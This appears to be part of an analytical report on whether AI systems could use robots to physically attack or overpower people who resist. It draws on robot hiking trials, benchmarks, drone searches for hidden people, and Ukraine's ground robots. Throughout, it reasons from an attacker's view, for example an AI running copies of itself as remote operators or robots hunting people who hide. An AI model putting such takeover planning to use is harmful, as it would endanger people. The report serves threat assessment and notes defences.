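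The shorter hike was 2.38 kilometres around a lake called Seealpsee, on a trail with cows, pastures and narrow stretches beside the water. In several places the supplied route would have led the robot into the lake, but it recognised the water and stayed on the path. Its autonomy rate was 97.5 percent, with three interventions. The first came at the lake's edge, where the operator stopped the robot because the shallow water blended into the ground. The second came after it lost the path on a steep, slippery slope and began exploring towards the lake. In the third, people had to lift it over a turnstile.

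Miki and colleagues attribute four of the five interventions to the segmentation model and the fifth to the gate, and none mainly to the vision-language model or the walking program. A better vision-language model alone would therefore probably not have prevented these failures, although newer segmentation models might have.

### How far a robot could get alone

An autonomy rate of 97 percent sounds close to full independence, but a robot that walks off a cliff in the remaining 3 percent does not finish the mission. The number of interventions per kilometre is more informative. If interventions fell at random, the chance of completing a walk without one would be

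chance = e^(−interventions per km × km)

Two interventions in 10.1 kilometres is about 0.2 per kilometre. At that rate, a robot would finish a 10-kilometre walk without help about one time in seven (e^(−2)), and a 30-kilometre walk about one time in 400. The Seealpsee robot had the higher autonomy rate but needed help more than six times as often per kilometre. It would finish about one 10-kilometre walk in 300,000 without help.

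These figures are rough because the team ran each hike only once. Two interventions in 10.1 kilometres are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.02 to 0.7 per kilometre. The chance of an unaided 10-kilometre walk could therefore be anywhere from under 0.1 percent to nearly 80 percent. The operator also stepped in early near the lake, where the robot might have recovered by itself.

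Miki and colleagues say the failures at the construction sites were highly reproducible, because the same features kept confusing the segmentation model. If a hundred robots with the same software had followed that route, most would probably have walked into the same fence. This is worse for an attacker than random failures, because defenders who discovered one such obstacle could build more.

An attacker with a working radio link would do much better, because remote operators could help the robots. At Zermatt the robot needed help 3.3 percent of the time, so one operator could in theory handle about 30 robots, and an AI system could supply as many operators as needed by running copies of itself. However, a remote operator could not have lifted the robot over the turnstile.

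Batteries are becoming less of a limit on long journeys. Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* describes a four-legged robot that ran the 42.2 kilometres in 4 hours 19 minutes 52 seconds on one charge. At the rate of help needed in Zermatt, a robot would need help about eight times over that distance.

### A mannequin and some road signs

The team compared ROAM with two other methods over a 1.2-kilometre course on a university campus in Zurich. One of these used only the shape of the ground. The other, ViNT, steered by comparing the camera's view with photographs the team had collected by driving the robot along the route beforehand.

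The team shifted part of the supplied route into bushes. ROAM found a way round, while the shape-only robot followed the route into the bushes and got stuck. Further on, a mannequin lay across the path. ROAM labelled it "human" and avoided it, but the shape-only robot and ViNT stepped on it. Next was a road works sign directing walkers off the path. ROAM crossed onto the grass and returned to the path after a second sign marked the end of the works. The shape-only robot walked into the construction site. ViNT hit a barrier, then went the wrong way through the grass.

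Each method ran the course once, but the team repeated the mannequin test ten times per method. ROAM reached its goal every time without touching the mannequin. The shape-only robot hit it every time, and ViNT hit it nine times. When the team placed the mannequin in random postures, ROAM brushed against it in three of ten runs, mostly because it misjudged thin parts such as the legs.

The course favoured ROAM, since neither rival could read, but the result is still good evidence that a robot can use written warnings that nobody programmed it to expect. The same ability makes the robot easy to mislead. In another test, it could reach its goal over grass or over wooden pallets. It stayed on the grass when a sign forbade it to step on the pallets, and took the pallets when there were signs on the grass, including one that falsely warned of a mine. People under attack could make signs like these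 with a marker pen and cardboard. An attacker could instruct its robots to ignore signs, but they would then ignore real warnings too.

### The same robot against an opponent

The people around ROAM wanted it to succeed, or at least did not interfere. Miki and colleagues acknowledge its limits, each of which would matter more if people were trying to stop it.

The team did its main field tests in daylight and mostly good visibility, with little testing at night or in heavy rain or fog. Without usable pictures, the robot would have only the shape of the ground to guide it. When the team switched off the risk scores in daylight, the robot left an asphalt path and walked through the snow beside it. People might therefore be safer from robots of this kind if they moved at night.

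ROAM also needs a supplied route, because the vision-language model could not read maps well enough to plan a long journey. A route is easy to supply on a Swiss trail, but people in hiding would avoid marked paths, and people defending themselves would block them. Both of the Zermatt interventions happened because builders had changed the ground since it was mapped, and defenders with a digger could do the same on purpose.

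To track where it is on the route, the robot also combines satellite positioning with lidar, motion sensors and the movement of its legs. In forest, the satellite position sometimes jumped by up to 20 metres. An opponent could also interfere with satellite signals, but this might not stop the robot quickly. In the team's measurements, the position from lidar alone was off by 1.4 metres on average, compared with 0.4 metres for all the sensors together. But the lidar estimate drifts, so a robot relying on it would tend to become less certain of its position the further it walked.

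ROAM's need for a mobile connection is a more serious weakness, but smaller models that run on the robot could remove it. In the team's tests on ordinary terrain, one small model scored 0.84 and the best large one scored 0.85. On 12 pictures of signs, however, the best large model scored 0.91, while two small ones scored 0.52 and 0.42. The small models could often read the words but did not connect them to the right object. The models tested are already old, and this limit will probably disappear first.

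The vision-language model has no sense of touch, so defenders could hide mud or ice under something that looks firm. Some robots can learn from what they feel as they walk. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a quadruped that uses this feedback to update its scores for how passable terrain is, but the navigation trials were simulated, with a goal only 15 metres away. The robot succeeded in all five trials, as did a version that had stopped learning.

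### Beyond the trail

Two American projects published in July 2026 tested wheeled vehicles away from established routes. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) made a map for their robot from satellite pictures, aerial lidar and public map data. They trained the mapping model on 1,130 kilometres of tracks that people had recorded while driving. The model learned to treat ground that somebody had driven over as passable and all other ground as unknown, because undriven ground may also be passable.

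At one Texas test site, a lake and the steep sides of a levee both looked like grass in the satellite picture. The robot's map correctly marked both as ground to avoid, and the robot drove along the level strip between them. A version without the map, which could see only its surroundings, climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to the water. On the four routes where the team tried both versions, the robot needed help once every 876 metres with the map, compared with once every 135 metres without it. The team considered the version without the map too risky to test near quarries.

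A map can also go out of date, and war would change the ground faster than the seasons do. Viswanath and colleagues note that a fixed map cannot show temporary obstacles or seasonal changes, though the robot did replan around a heap of sand that was missing from its map.

Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, used satellite images to train an all-terrain vehicle to recognise which distant gaps and trails in its camera image were likely to lead somewhere. The vehicle had no overhead map while driving. Its goals were 160 to 350 metres away, too far to reach in a straight line. Over five courses it needed two interventions and 326 seconds, compared with 16 interventions and 504 seconds without long-range vision.

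The team counted an intervention when the vehicle entered a dead end and would have had to double back. An attacker's vehicle could turn round, so the count may exaggerate the problem. But the program does not store openings that are no longer in view, so the vehicle might have trouble finding the right one after turning.

| Trial | Distance | Interventions | Interventions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
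| Zermatt hike (Miki and colleagues) | 10.1 km | 2 | 0.2 |
| Seealpsee hike (Miki and colleagues) | 2.38 km | 3 | 1.3 |
| Seven off-road routes with an overhead map (Viswanath and colleagues) | about 5.8 km | 8 | 1.4 |
| Five off-road courses by camera (Sivaprakasam and colleagues) | just over 1.5 km | 2 | about 1.3 |

The teams used different machines, ground and rules for when a person should step in, so it is partly coincidence that three of the rates are so close. But Zermatt looks like the exception in the table, either because the trail was easier or because the robot was lucky. In all four trials, a robot travelling several kilometres would usually have needed human help.

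### Finding people who hide

A robot that reached the right valley would still have to find the people in it. Most of the evidence on this comes from search and rescue, where the missing person usually wants to be found.

Drones detect people much more reliably when the people are moving. For *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) flew a drone over a trail and the edge of some trees. From 117 metres up, a standard detection program had a walking person among its 16 best guesses in up to 92 percent of the video frames. When a person in earth-coloured clothes stayed still, the programs tested did so in 0 to 7.5 percent of frames. These figures come from one site and a few hundred samples, but the gap is large.

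False alarms would also waste an attacker's time. In photographs of mountain locations that were new to the programs, the best combination found 62 percent of the people and raised more than one false alarm per photograph. Those photographs contained almost two people each on average. Most pictures of a real forest contain nobody, so at the same rate of false alarms, a thousand of them would produce over a thousand false alarms and perhaps a handful of real finds. Venkat and Anjali describe a real search in which Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames. The detector had found 84 percent of people in a standard test, but it produced no useful lead in this search. It labelled bushes and rocks as people and missed members of the search team.

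Heat is a better clue under trees. In earlier field experiments by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, a drone combined thermal images from many points along its path, which blurred the leaves and made warm bodies underneath stand out. It found 38 of 42 hidden people and raised one false alert. But it flew at walking pace, about 35 metres up, and covered only six hectares in eight flights. At that rate, a square kilometre would take about 133 flights. The method also works only if people are warmer than their surroundings and keep still. Keeping still to fool a colour camera therefore makes a person easier to detect with this method, so a fleet with both kinds of camera would be much harder to hide from.

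Other studies confirm that the choice of sensor matters. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) found that combining thermal and ordinary images made objects under thin tree cover stand out more, while lidar helped little. *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026) argues that colour and thermal cameras fail under forest canopy and among rugged rocks, and proposes using radio signals instead because they pass through such cover. This would presumably work only if the person being sought carried a device that transmits.

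Programs that search for whatever an operator describes in words are more flexible, but *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that different reasonable descriptions of the same task lead to different detections.

A searcher can also try to predict where people will go. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, had a robot play hide-and-seek against another robot that a person steered. The seeker keeps a list of the hider's possible goals and updates the probability of each as it watches. Suppose it thinks that the hider is equally likely to be going to the attic or the cellar. It learns nothing in a corridor that leads to both. At the stairs, someone bound for the attic might go up nine times in ten, and someone bound for the cellar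 once in ten. If the hider goes up, the probability of the attic becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The robot therefore tries to drive the hider towards places like the stairs, where the hider's next move reveals the most. In simulation and in a small physical demonstration, it caught the hider faster than a robot that explored at random or one that simply chased the hider on sight.

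People can also use mathematics to hide. *Visibility in Polygonal Environments with Holes* (2026) presents an algorithm for finding the spots that are hardest to see from anywhere a searcher might be, and gives the example of climbers evading a drone. The hide-and-seek robot also had an advantage that a real attacker would lack. It was given all the hider's possible goals and relied on the assumption that the hider would stick to one, but people fleeing a real attack could switch goals.

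## The gap between solving problems and acting in the physical world

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, but they could not load a washing machine. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models ten attempts each at using a simulated humanoid to move clothes from a chair into a washing machine. No attempt ended with any clothes in the machine.

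An AI can produce a proof, a program or a report by working only with symbols. An attack would also require physical action in places that nobody has prepared for the robot.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

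Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, move and grab things for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. People find it easy to cross a room because the difficult processing is unconscious. They are bad at algebra, which is why it feels hard to them and why a machine can outperform them without being very good at it.

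Nearly four decades later, the paradox holds better for some skills than for others. A humanoid robot has now run a half-marathon faster than any person, even though running is an ancient skill. Computers were poor at language, a recent skill, until long after one had beaten the world chess champion. People may also notice the tasks that fit the paradox more than those that don't. Hardly anyone remarks that telling day from night is easy for both humans and machines, or that forecasting the weather two months ahead is hard for both.

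The best model that Artificial Analysis tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, played a melody on a toy piano and did sums on an abacus correctly every time. Most children would find the laundry easier, as Moravec would have predicted. But how long ago a skill evolved does not explain the difference very well, because playing the piano also takes control of the fingers. A simpler explanation is that piano keys are rigid and stay in place, whereas a shirt has a different shape every time someone puts it down.

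Another possible explanation is that AI learns a skill more easily when developers can simulate the practice and score it automatically. They could do both for robots learning to run. An AI learning to prove theorems has similar advantages, which a robot learning to do housework mostly lacks.

### Why physical jobs are harder to learn

A program called a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof, so an AI can try a huge number of proofs without a person reading any of them. Physical work takes longer to check. In the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 test, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks, such as tying a knot, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology article, reports that XDOF can run all 480 trials in a day on six workstations, but that people label the sub-steps, failed grasps and collisions.

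A failed proof also wastes only computing time. A robot that drops a plate breaks it, and someone has to sweep up before the robot can try again. Failure does less harm in some physical tasks. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The results were very good after five iterations, and the earlier attempts presumably wasted little more than paint. But if a robot attacking a house needed five attempts to open the door, the four failures would warn the people inside.

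Robots also have much less data to learn from. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, developers usually have a person steer the robot through a task hundreds of times, then train a model on the recordings. If each recording takes two minutes, recording one task 300 times takes ten hours. People need far less practice. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that humans adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

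Large models are also slow. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which language models controlled robots. In one set of trials, the complete system averaged 16.7 planning decisions and 32.5 minutes per task, or nearly two minutes per decision. A program that controls walking can't be that slow, because the robot would fall over. A two-minute pause doesn't matter when a robot is putting blocks in a box, but a person it was chasing could get a few hundred metres away in that time.

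The same trials show how much robots depend on feedback. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, it made more than twice as many decisions and its average time rose to 58 minutes. When they removed the record of its earlier actions, the model twice picked up a block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

A lack of touch sensing may be another cause, as Brooks argues, but cameras are enough for some delicate jobs. The designer of the household test in Scientific American had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both by vision alone. This result isn't evidence against Brooks's narrower claim about videos of human hands, because these robots learned from recordings of robots.

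Sometimes the model lacks practical knowledge. In the simulated contest, one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. A failure like this is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it, but a building contains many objects that could cause similar failures.

### Naming hazards and drawing paths

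The cleanest evidence of where language models go wrong comes from an experiment Miki and colleagues did with photographs, separately from their hikes. They chose 27 indoor and outdoor scenes, marked the safe ground by hand, and had a vision-language model help plan a path across each picture.

In ROAM's method, the model only named things and rated their risks, as on the hikes, and a standard algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star") drew the path. A* looks for the route with the lowest total cost, and always extends the partial route for which this sum is smallest:

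cost so far + estimated cost of the rest

In the alternative methods, the vision-language model did the spatial reasoning itself, either by writing out the path as a list of points in the image or by choosing from labels the team had drawn on the image. The team also tried a straight line to the goal, which needs no model.

| Method | Share of path on safe ground | Goals reached, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
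| Model names hazards, A* draws the path | 99.1% | 27 |
| Straight line | 90.0% | 27 |
| Model chooses from labels (five versions) | 63.9% to 88.0% | 1 to 5 |
| Model draws the path from an instruction | 71.4% | 5 |
| Model draws the path to a given goal | 67.0% | 3 |

The model did worse by drawing the path than it would have by ignoring the picture and going straight ahead. It could evidently distinguish grass from water, because ROAM's method relied on it to do so, but it had trouble turning what it recognised into positions.

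Two details make the comparison a little less stark. The version working from an instruction, such as to follow the path, had no goal coordinate to aim for, so the five goals it reached are not a fair measure. The test also used still pictures, and a moving robot can correct its path as it gets closer, so a poor first drawing might matter less. Even so, the version that was given the goal coordinate reached it in only three scenes.

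Newer models are better at spatial judgement. The team photographed stairs with steps between 13 and 18 centimetres high and asked three generations of Google's Gemini to estimate the height. Gemini 2.5 was wrong by about 1.8 centimetres on average, and sometimes by more than five. Gemini 3.0 and 3.5 were wrong by about 0.7 on average. But when the team told the models that the robot could not climb steps above 15 centimetres, even the newest ones repeatedly rated stairs as low risk when the steps were half a centimetre or a centimetre over that limit. Estimates for the same staircase also changed with the camera angle.

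Other teams have found a similar division of labour useful. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a trained robot program called π0.5, working together, succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on part of the RoboDojo benchmark.

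Robots sometimes perform better when the language model does more of the work, though. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25 percent of attempts at a simple test when it used text descriptions to choose from a menu of ready-made movements. When it guided the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at a harder test, at about $5 per attempt. Newer models can evidently do some of the spatial work that the model in the photograph experiment could not.

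### What robots managed in 2026

In the laundry benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2. The simulated humanoid had 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tested each model in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

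GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded every time in four of them: the piano, the abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without moving a package. These accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. In the other six tasks, which included watering plants and carrying a box to a shelf, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. The nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

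Models score lower on physical robots. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of trials on Ember-0. The best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in another benchmark, RoboDojo-RC, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. Success at playing the piano in a simulator is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with real objects.

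The most useful comparison with humans comes from *Introducing PhAIL*, which describes a benchmark for picking up and moving items. It predates GPT-6 Astra:

| Who did the picking | Items per hour |
|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 |
| Person, steering the robot remotely | 330 |
| Best AI model, controlling the robot | 64 |

The person was about four times slower working through the robot than by hand, and the AI was about five times slower than the person using the robot. Cotra and Lee could each find support in these results. Better software might make the robot five times faster, as Cotra would expect, but it would still be about four times slower than a person working by hand. Some of that remaining gap might come from the remote controls rather than the robot's body. The AI also needed a person's help every four minutes, or 120 times in an eight-hour shift.

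Programs trained specifically for robots do better on some tasks. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and instructions and outputs movements. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model managed 0, 29 and 0 percent on the same tasks.

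In the headline trial, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), but Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took. If it made 50 attempts and succeeded in 48, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 99.5 percent.

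### A production line and an unknown building

A production line is one of the easiest places for a robot to work. Engineers decide where the bins stand, how bright the light is and which brackets the robot picks up. The robot repeats the job many times, so the engineers can find out why it fails and remove the cause. If it drops a bracket, a worker can pick it up.

A robot in an unfamiliar building faces most problems for the first time. A door may open towards it or be chained on the inside, the stairwell may be dark, or someone may have wedged a chair under a handle. Engineers could prepare the robot for any one of these, but they would not know which one it would face. A 96 percent success rate with brackets is therefore weak evidence of how often the same robot could get through a stranger's house.

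People could also hinder a robot controlled by a language model by interfering with its camera. In the simulated contest, all four models scored lower when the researchers added noise to the camera picture or covered part of the lens. Smoke, mud or paint might have a similar effect on a real robot.

An attacker could also prepare by building a copy of an important site, such as a power station's control room, and having its robots rehearse there. That might work for a single strike on a few targets, provided the defenders did not change the layout. A sustained attack on millions of homes would involve too many different buildings to rehearse this way. The Mercedes-Benz trial is more relevant to whether robots could manufacture things, because an attacker could arrange its own factory to suit them. However, factories also rely on workers' unwritten knowledge.

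### Twenty steps in a row

Physical jobs usually consist of many steps, and one failure can ruin the rest. To replace a robot's motor, for example, a mechanic has to find the right screws, remove them, unplug a cable and then do everything in reverse. Suppose that a job has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each 96 percent of the time. If failures are independent and the robot never retries, its chance of finishing is

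0.96^20 ≈ 0.44

The robot would fail more often than it finished, even though someone watching any single step would probably see it succeed.

Retries can change this completely. If the robot can repeat any failed step once, both attempts have to fail before the job does. The chance of that is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 percent per step, and the robot finishes about 97 percent of jobs. But it has to notice the failure, and it must not have broken anything. The table shows what happens when these conditions hold only some of the time:

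| Assumption | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 96% | 44% |
| One retry after every failure | 99.84% | 97% |
| One retry, but one failure in four breaks something | 98.88% | 80% |
| One retry, but the robot notices only half its failures | 97.92% | 66% |

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Another retry would not have helped the model that kept putting its block down in the same wrong way. On the other hand, failures may be concentrated in a few robots. If 4 percent of robots had a faulty camera and failed at everything while the rest never failed, 96 percent would finish the whole job.

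Theorem-proving also involves long chains of steps, but almost every error is reversible, because an AI can return to the last correct line any number of times. Factory designers can sometimes make errors in physical work reversible too, by adding trays that catch dropped screws and sensors that detect missing ones. Few buildings that a robot might attack would be set up this way.

### How fast the gap is closing

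Robots improved quickly in the autumn of 2026, which is the best reason to doubt that the gap will last. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of trials on the Ember-0 test, and GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled that rate two months later. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF now expects that models may soon score too highly for the test to be useful.

Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, found a similar acceleration on five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. If the pace since September continued for another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the average pace of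 the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them.

The faster forecast depends on very little data. Two models released eight days apart produced most of the recent jump, and programs built specially for robots have stayed on the slower trend. Playground suggests that AI companies have begun to train their language models specifically for robots, because the newest models control robots much better than their programming skill would predict. If so, progress could stay fast while companies make the easier improvements, and then slow down.

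An 80 percent success rate is also low for long jobs. A robot with an 80 percent chance of completing each step, and no retries, would finish about 1 percent of 20-step jobs. But robots can become very reliable when developers concentrate on a few tasks. RL-100, a system that learned from human demonstrations and then from trial and error on real robots, completed all 1,000 of its test attempts across eight tasks.

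AI may also close part of the gap by programming robots. In August 2025, two teams of people with no robotics expertise competed to make a robot dog perform a series of tasks, one with help from Claude and one without. The Claude model of the time could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a newer model working without human help was about 20 times faster than the fastest team at the tasks people had completed, but that language models are still far from solving robotics. An AI that can write software for an unfamiliar robot in minutes would remove a delay for attackers, but it would not give the robot better hands.

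A convincing test of whether the gap had closed would use about 100 buildings that the robot's developers had never seen. People independent of the developers would choose the jobs, such as clearing a blocked doorway, finding a named tool or replacing a pump. The robot would get no practice in the building and no help, and breaking something important would count as a failure. For comparison, two people would do the same jobs, one by hand and one by steering the same kind of robot.

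If the AI did the jobs as quickly and reliably as the person working by hand, the gap would have closed for those jobs. If it matched only the person steering the robot, the remaining problem would be the robot's body, sensors or controls. To finish 95 percent of 20-step jobs, a robot would have to complete each step, including any retries, about 99.7 percent of the time. A further round in which the occupants could lock doors and switch off the lights would be closer to the conditions of an attack.

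## What armed ground robots in Ukraine show about keeping up a fight

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a real test of whether robots can keep fighting people who resist. Thousands of ground robots work there near soldiers who are trying to blow them up, whereas the people around a robot on a production line or a mountain path usually want it to succeed.

Most of these robots run on wheels or tracks, and people steer them from a distance. Ukraine needs them because flying drones have made the ground near the front too dangerous for trucks and other ordinary vehicles to bring in supplies or take out the wounded. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) describes a "kill zone" full of Russian first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually to crash into a target.

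### A fleet that mostly carries supplies

Ukrainian units recorded about 102,000 ground-robot missions between 1 January and 20 August 2026, according to monthly figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026) puts the total at 203,019 by the end of November. November's 31,769 missions were about 11 times as many as in November 2025, for which dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026) gives a figure of just over 2,900.

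Some of this growth may come from better reporting. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* reports that the number of units submitting figures rose from 117 to 230 in five months. If those numbers are for January and May, the average unit reported about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so the increase up to then would have come from more units reporting. Many of the newly reporting units had probably just received robots, but others may have had them already.

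Units also have a reason to report everything they can, because successful missions earn them equipment points, as drone hits do. Specialists at Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, check the results. Since units log successful missions, the total may leave out trips where the robot never arrived.

Few of the missions involve shooting. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. In September, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reported only "dozens" of assault missions so far. The 203,019 missions are therefore good evidence that robots can deliver supplies under fire, but much weaker evidence that they can fight.

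Any force that fights for weeks needs deliveries of ammunition, water and batteries. Robots can now carry much of this over the last few kilometres, where people are most likely to be killed, but people still load the robots. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots carried 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later.

### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The best-known fighting robot of the war is a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian firm DevDroid. NC13, a company of soldiers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps that specialises in armed ground robots, says the robot took the place of infantry at a contested crossroads for 45 days. Russian troops never broke through and no Ukrainian soldier died holding the position, according to *Our terminator* (2025), an announcement by the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform.

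The robot relied on drones and a remote operator, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*. The drones watched the area continuously and sent what they saw to the operator, who was about 10 kilometres from the robot. The operator fired the gun once someone had confirmed a threat.

The robot's main task was to stop Russian soldiers from moving, and other weapons often made the final attack. Yurii Poritskyi, DevDroid's chief executive, described the tactic in *Сам проти російської піхоти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. When the robot's machine gun opened fire, the soldiers lay down, and Ukrainian grenade launchers or FPV drones then attacked them.

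The robot also had to leave its post regularly. Every two days, a crew about four kilometres from the line of contact serviced it, which took about four hours at first and two after the unit had bought more batteries. These details come from Business Insider's interview with NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, as summarised in Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, adds that the crew cleaned the gun, reloaded it and charged the batteries.

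On this schedule, the crew would have serviced the robot about 22 times in 45 days. If each service took four hours, the robot could have been at its post for at most 44 of every 48 hours, or 92 percent of the time. Travel to and from the post would have reduced this further.

Makar described a different schedule to DevDroid. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, he said the robot drove to its forward position each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty, holds line for 45 days* also says the unit deployed the robot daily. Poritskyi's account is closer to this schedule, since he says the robot went out, held the position, came back to recharge and went out again.

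Both schedules could be accurate. The robot may have spent its nights under cover near the crossroads and gone further back for servicing every second day. In that case it was at its forward position for perhaps half the time, and "held a position for 45 days" means something closer to 45 daytime shifts. Another weapon or soldiers must have covered the crossroads while the robot was away, unless the Russians failed to exploit its absence.

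The date is also uncertain. Washington Technology puts the operation in the summer of 2025, while Poritskyi puts it in the summer of 2024. According to Charter 97, NC13 was set up only in September 2025. In the Telegraph's account, the robot fired on Russian groups that tried to slip through in fog, rain and snow, which suggests it wasn't summer. Zinkevych may have led the same soldiers under another unit name before September, or people may have merged several deployments into one story.

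The accounts also differ on whether the Russians knew they were fighting a robot. In The Telegraph's version, they never realised it and never hit the robot. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*, they tried several times to destroy it. If the Russians did not know, the 45 days are weaker evidence that such a robot could survive against an enemy that was looking for it.

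These accounts all come from the unit, its parent corps or the manufacturer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, for example, relies on DevDroid's interview with the commander. DevDroid sells the robot for $26,000 to $29,000, so the story also serves as advertising. The corps later released a video, but footage of a robot firing cannot confirm that it held a crossroads for six weeks, and the unit has not given the crossroads' exact location.

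Something like this operation probably happened, because the robot and its crew could do everything it required. But the robot carries only 300 rounds, which a heavy machine gun can fire in less than a minute. To make them last two days, the operator must have fired in short bursts with long gaps between them.

### The people behind the robot

"Only the UGV system was present at the position," Zinkevych said of the 45 days. This may well be true of the crossroads, but many people worked further back. The table lists the jobs people did during the operation, or do to keep such robots fighting, with a rough judgement of whether an AI without a body could take over each one.

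| Job | Who did it | Could software alone do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving the robot and aiming the gun | An operator about 10 km away | Partly |
| Watching for approaching soldiers | The crews of the drones overhead | Partly, but someone has to charge and launch the drones |
| Choosing where the robot should go | A command and observation post | Probably |
| Deciding to fire | The operator and commanders | Yes, if the attacker accepts mistakes |
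| Attacking soldiers whom the gun had pinned down | The crews of grenade launchers and FPV drones | Only the aiming |
| Cleaning the gun, reloading and charging | A crew about 4 km from the line of contact | No |
| Recovering damaged robots | The operators of other robots | Partly |
| Training operators | Instructors | Yes, by copying a program |
| Buying batteries and raising money | The unit and its donors | Probably |
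| Making robots, ammunition and parts | Factory workers | No |

Defence Leaders reports that recruits from civilian life often need up to six weeks of training for some of these jobs. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that ground robots are much harder to operate than flying drones because they face many more obstacles, and that a drone pilot cannot immediately drive one.

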